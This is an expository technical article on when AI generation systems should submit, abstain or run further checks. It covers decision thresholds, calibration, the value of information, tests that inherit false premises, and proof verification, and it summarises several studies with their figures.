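A tie-breaker can't help when every passing candidate is wrong. In SELF-POT, Yang and colleagues found 26 tied pools like this and only 13 that mixed correct and wrong candidates. When all the candidates are wrong, a system does better to submit nothing and either ask the user what the request means or pass the task to a person. Asking the user makes sense when the model has misread the request, as with program D in the median example, because new samples would probably repeat the mistake. If the task is beyond the model's ability, human review is the better choice.

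These pools are hard to recognise because candidates that share a mistake agree with one another just as correct ones do. The system therefore needs an estimate of how likely its chosen candidate is to be correct, and a rule for deciding whether that is likely enough.

### The threshold for submitting

Suppose a correct submission gains g, a wrong one loses c, and abstaining (submitting nothing) gains and loses nothing. If the chosen candidate is correct with probability q, submitting it is worth on average

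$$qg-(1-q)c$$

This is positive when

$$q>\frac{c}{g+c}$$

If a wrong submission does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, then c = 4g and the threshold is 0.8. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 0.5.

Declining may also be worth something. If a person can always complete the task correctly at a cost of h, declining is worth g − h, and the threshold for submitting rises to 1 − h/(g + c). With c = 4g and h = g/2, the system should submit only when the probability that its output is correct is above 0.9.

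Abstention could be worth much more than tie-breaking when c = 4g, so that each correct submission scores one point and each wrong one loses four. On SELF-POT's tied pools, always submitting the earliest candidate scores 315, and a perfect selector that always submits scores 335. Keeping the earliest-candidate rule but declining every pool whose candidates are all wrong would score 419. A detector that caught only a quarter of those pools and raised no false alarms would still improve on the earliest-candidate rule by more than the perfect selector does.

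### Why a ranking isn't enough

A tie-breaker needs only a ranking that puts a correct candidate first, but the threshold requires a calibrated probability. If only 60 per cent of the candidates a critic scores at 0.9 are correct, the critic may still rank every pool perfectly, but with c = 4g, each of those submissions loses g on average. A critic with low calibration error, such as SWE-RM, is therefore useful for applying the threshold.

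The critic has to be well calibrated on the candidates the system would submit, which are the top scorers among those that passed the tests. Since top scores are often overestimates, a critic that is well calibrated over all patches can still score these winners too high. A safer method is to group past winners by score and count how many in each group were correct. About 250 labelled winners with similar scores are enough to estimate a success rate near 0.8 to within five percentage points.

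### The value of a further check

Before it abstains, the system can run another test, ask the user a question or get a judge's opinion. Such a check is worth doing only if some result would change which candidate the system submits, or whether it submits one at all.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, give a formula for a system that must always submit something. Let $\mu_i$ be the probability that candidate i is correct given what the system knows now, and $\mu_i(o)$ the same probability after a check gives result o. The value of the check is

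$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_i \mu_i(o)\right]-\max_i \mu_i$$

The first term is the average chance of success if the system chooses after seeing the result, and the second is its chance of success if it chooses now. We can allow for abstention by replacing each maximum with the payoff of the best available option, where abstaining has a payoff of zero.

Suppose only A and B are left in the median example, and the system knows one is correct but considers them equally likely. With c = 4g, submitting either one loses 1.5g on average, so the system should abstain. It could instead run both on [1, 2, 3, 10] and ask which output is right.

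| Who answers | Chance that the favoured program is correct | Best decision | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who is always right | 100% | Submit | g |
| A judge who is right 85% of the time | 85% | Submit | 0.25g |
| A judge who is right 75% of the time | 75% | Abstain | 0 |

The weaker judge would raise the system's accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent if the system had to submit something. But here the system would abstain whatever the judge answered, so it has no reason to consult the judge.

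Two such judges can be worth consulting together. If their errors are independent, they agree 62.5 per cent of the time and are right in 90 per cent of those cases, so the pair is worth about 0.31g. A system that assesses the value of each check separately would never consult the first judge. Zhang and colleagues' method works this way, and they acknowledge that it can miss useful combinations.

Some checks have no value because they can't separate the candidates. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) describes this in programs for industrial controllers. In 15 pools, a correct program tied with the wrong one the system chose. In 13 of them, the two programs behaved identically on the public tests, so separating them would have required new inputs, and correcting the tests' expected outputs would not have helped.

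### Best-of-Evidence on medical images

*Best-of-Evidence* also gives a limit on what any set of checks can add. Let I be the information that the results provide about which candidates are correct, beyond what the first score already contained, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a system that submits one candidate, and under a technical assumption about how correctness varies, the gain in the chance of success is at most

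$$\sqrt{I/2}$$

The judge with 75 per cent accuracy provides about 0.13 nats of information, which limits the gain in accuracy to 25.6 percentage points. The actual gain is 25 points. Rerunning a deterministic test provides no new information, so both the limit and the gain are zero.

The experiments used questions about medical images, where a system can often check part of an answer but not the whole. A model from the Qwen family wrote 16 answers to each question. A larger model then checked individual claims, such as which body part an image shows. Each result counted for every answer that made the claim and against every answer that denied it. One reply about [1, 2, 3, 10] likewise tests every program in the pool.

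The gains over a majority vote were small, between 0.26 and 0.58 percentage points on the four datasets, and only two were clearly different from zero. Choosing checks by their estimated value clearly beat checking random claims on only one dataset, where random checking did worse than the vote. The researchers also estimated the reliability of each kind of check on the same questions they used for scoring, which may have inflated the method's measured gains.

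The checks were weak. The larger model's judgements of single claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 means that a check can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Many pools also contained no correct answer. On the hardest dataset, MedXpertQA-MM, the vote failed on 1,333 questions, and for 706 of them all 16 answers were wrong. These results show that a sound rule for choosing checks can't make up for uninformative ones, but they are of little use for judging code, where running a program can provide much stronger evidence.

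### Tests that inherit a false premise

A check also loses value if it starts from the same mistake as the candidates. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Trap* by adding one misleading sentence to programming tasks. They added a claim that the input was already sorted to HumanEval+ and MBPP tasks, and a false limit on the input's size to LiveCodeBench tasks. They left the hidden tests unchanged. Each model wrote 64 programs per task, and the system chose the one that passed the most model-written tests.

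The false sentence lowered the share of tasks solved in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.4 percentage points overall. In nine of the 11, more pools had no correct program. The system also missed more of the correct programs that did exist. The share of traps, the researchers' term for cases where the pool contains a correct program but the system chooses a wrong one, rose by 4.3 points.

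The reason is that the false sentence also affects the generated tests. On HumanEval+, 41 per cent of the lists in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's tests were unsorted when the task was unchanged, but only 22 per cent were when the prompt falsely stated that the input would be sorted. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead made almost no difference. With one set of programs held fixed, removing the false sentence from only the test-writing prompt lowered the trap rate by 2.9 to 7.9 points, depending on which model wrote the tests. Increasing the number of tests from five to 30 without removing the sentence hardly helped.

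Arguably, a program that relies on sorted input is doing what the request allows, so the fault lies with the request. If so, asking the user to clarify is more attractive than improving the selector. The system could ask whether the input might be unsorted, and the user could correct the request before the system chose a program.

To decide when to ask, the system needs a way to predict traps. He and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do this using 13 features available before hidden testing, such as the gap between the top scores and the number of different pass-and-fail patterns. On HumanEval+ it reached an AUC of 0.846. The three features that describe the tests themselves, including the share of unsorted lists, reached only 0.539 on their own.

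The classifier also worked to some extent in new settings. After training on Qwen 7B's HumanEval+ results, it flagged the riskiest fifth of the tasks for Qwen 32B, and 36.8 per cent of these were traps, compared with 10.1 per cent of all tasks. At most 63 per cent of the flagged submissions could therefore have been correct, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 should decline them as a group. On MBPP, a different benchmark, 31.8 per cent of the flagged tasks were traps, compared with 16.7 per cent overall, and the classifier missed more than 60 per cent of the traps.

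A submission with a low trap score can still be wrong. By definition, a trap has a correct program in the pool, so the classifier was trained to give low scores to pools with no correct program, as well as to successes. Its raw scores also aren't calibrated probabilities, because training gave traps and other tasks equal total weight even though traps were much rarer. For deciding when to abstain, it would be better to train the same kind of classifier to predict whether the submission is wrong for any reason.

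The researchers also used the classifier to decide which tasks needed more checking. For risky tasks, they generated a few extra programs and asked a model whether each candidate relied on unjustified assumptions. This raised the share of HumanEval+ tasks that Qwen 7B solved from 77.0 to 81.8 per cent, a gain of only about seven tasks, while extra tests from the original prompt raised it to just 78.0. Most of the gain remained when the reviewing model also saw the false sentence, so asking a different kind of question seems to have mattered more than hiding the mistake.

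### When a second opinion makes the choice worse

In principle, a check that uses no resources can't reduce the expected payoff, because the system can ignore the result. But the check can do harm if the system always follows the result. *Selecting or Solving?* gives an example with multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times, and a second model looked at frames from the video and chose one of the answers.

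On VRBench, a majority vote was right about 91 per cent of the time. Letting Muse Spark 1.1 choose instead lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, and letting GPT-5.6 Sol choose lowered it by 1.6. Both models must have overruled the vote more often when it was right than when it was wrong. On TempCompass, where the vote was right 79 per cent of the time, Muse raised accuracy by 7.9 points and Sol by 9.4. When a stronger model wrote the TempCompass answers, the vote's accuracy rose to 87.5 per cent and Muse no longer improved on it.

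A second model may also succeed by answering the question itself. On TempCompass, Muse was about one point more accurate when it answered without seeing the candidates than when it chose among them, so paying for eight candidates had no benefit. The researchers recommend three steps, using a labelled sample:

1. If the majority vote is already close to the highest level at which a second model has helped, keep the vote.
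2. Otherwise, try a clearly stronger model from a different family.
3. If that model's choices don't beat the vote, use either the vote or the model's own answers, whichever is more accurate.

The ceiling in the first step is uncertain because it rests on only two sets of answers. Even when the vote's accuracy is well below that ceiling, a model may not improve on it. On MLVU-Test, the vote was right about 73 per cent of the time, and neither model did clearly better. The study always submitted an answer, so it doesn't show whether a system should abstain when the vote and the second model disagree.

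### Rejecting wrong proofs without losing correct ones

If people review whatever the system doesn't reject, a wrong candidate that gets through wastes a reviewer's time, but a correct one that the system rejects may be lost for good. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (October 2026) studies this problem for mathematical proofs. It caps the share of valid proofs that a verifier may reject and, within that limit, tries to reject as many invalid ones as possible.

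Let p be the share of proofs that are valid, R the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejects, and F the share of valid proofs that it rejects. The number of proofs people must review for each valid one they find is

$$1+\frac{(1-p)(1-R)}{p(1-F)}$$

If one proof in ten is valid and nobody filters them, people review ten proofs for each valid one.

The paper's method, OSVerify, separates finding possible errors from confirming them. One model searches the whole proof and then smaller parts of it. A second step judges each proposed error 16 times, and the system rejects the proof if enough judgements confirm that any one error is serious. The researchers compared this with 16 votes on the proof as a whole. The table shows the share of invalid proofs each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b while rejecting at most 5 per cent of valid ones.

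| Proofs | Votes on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained error checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Based on the Putnam figures, if one proof in ten were valid, voting would require 6.8 reviews per valid proof, OSVerify 3.8, and the trained checker about two.

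For this table, the researchers set the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they scored, which a deployed system couldn't do. They also tested thresholds set on 100 other valid Putnam proofs. With a 5 per cent target, OSVerify without the trained checker rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and two of 50 valid ones. Voting rejected no proofs, because its threshold had to be higher than any proof could score.

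The Putnam results have the same weakness as some datasets of overfitted patches. The valid proofs were official solutions and the invalid ones came from language models, so the verifier could have used differences in style to tell them apart. On Hard2Verify, models wrote both the valid and invalid proofs, and OSVerify still did better than voting. But that set has only 37 valid proofs, so a 5 per cent cap on false rejections allows only one.

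A cap on false rejections also doesn't make the remaining candidates safe to submit. If one proof in ten were valid, only about 26 per cent of the proofs that OSVerify let through on the Putnam problems would be valid, or about 50 per cent with the trained checker. Both figures are far below a threshold of 80 per cent, so a person would still have to check each proof.
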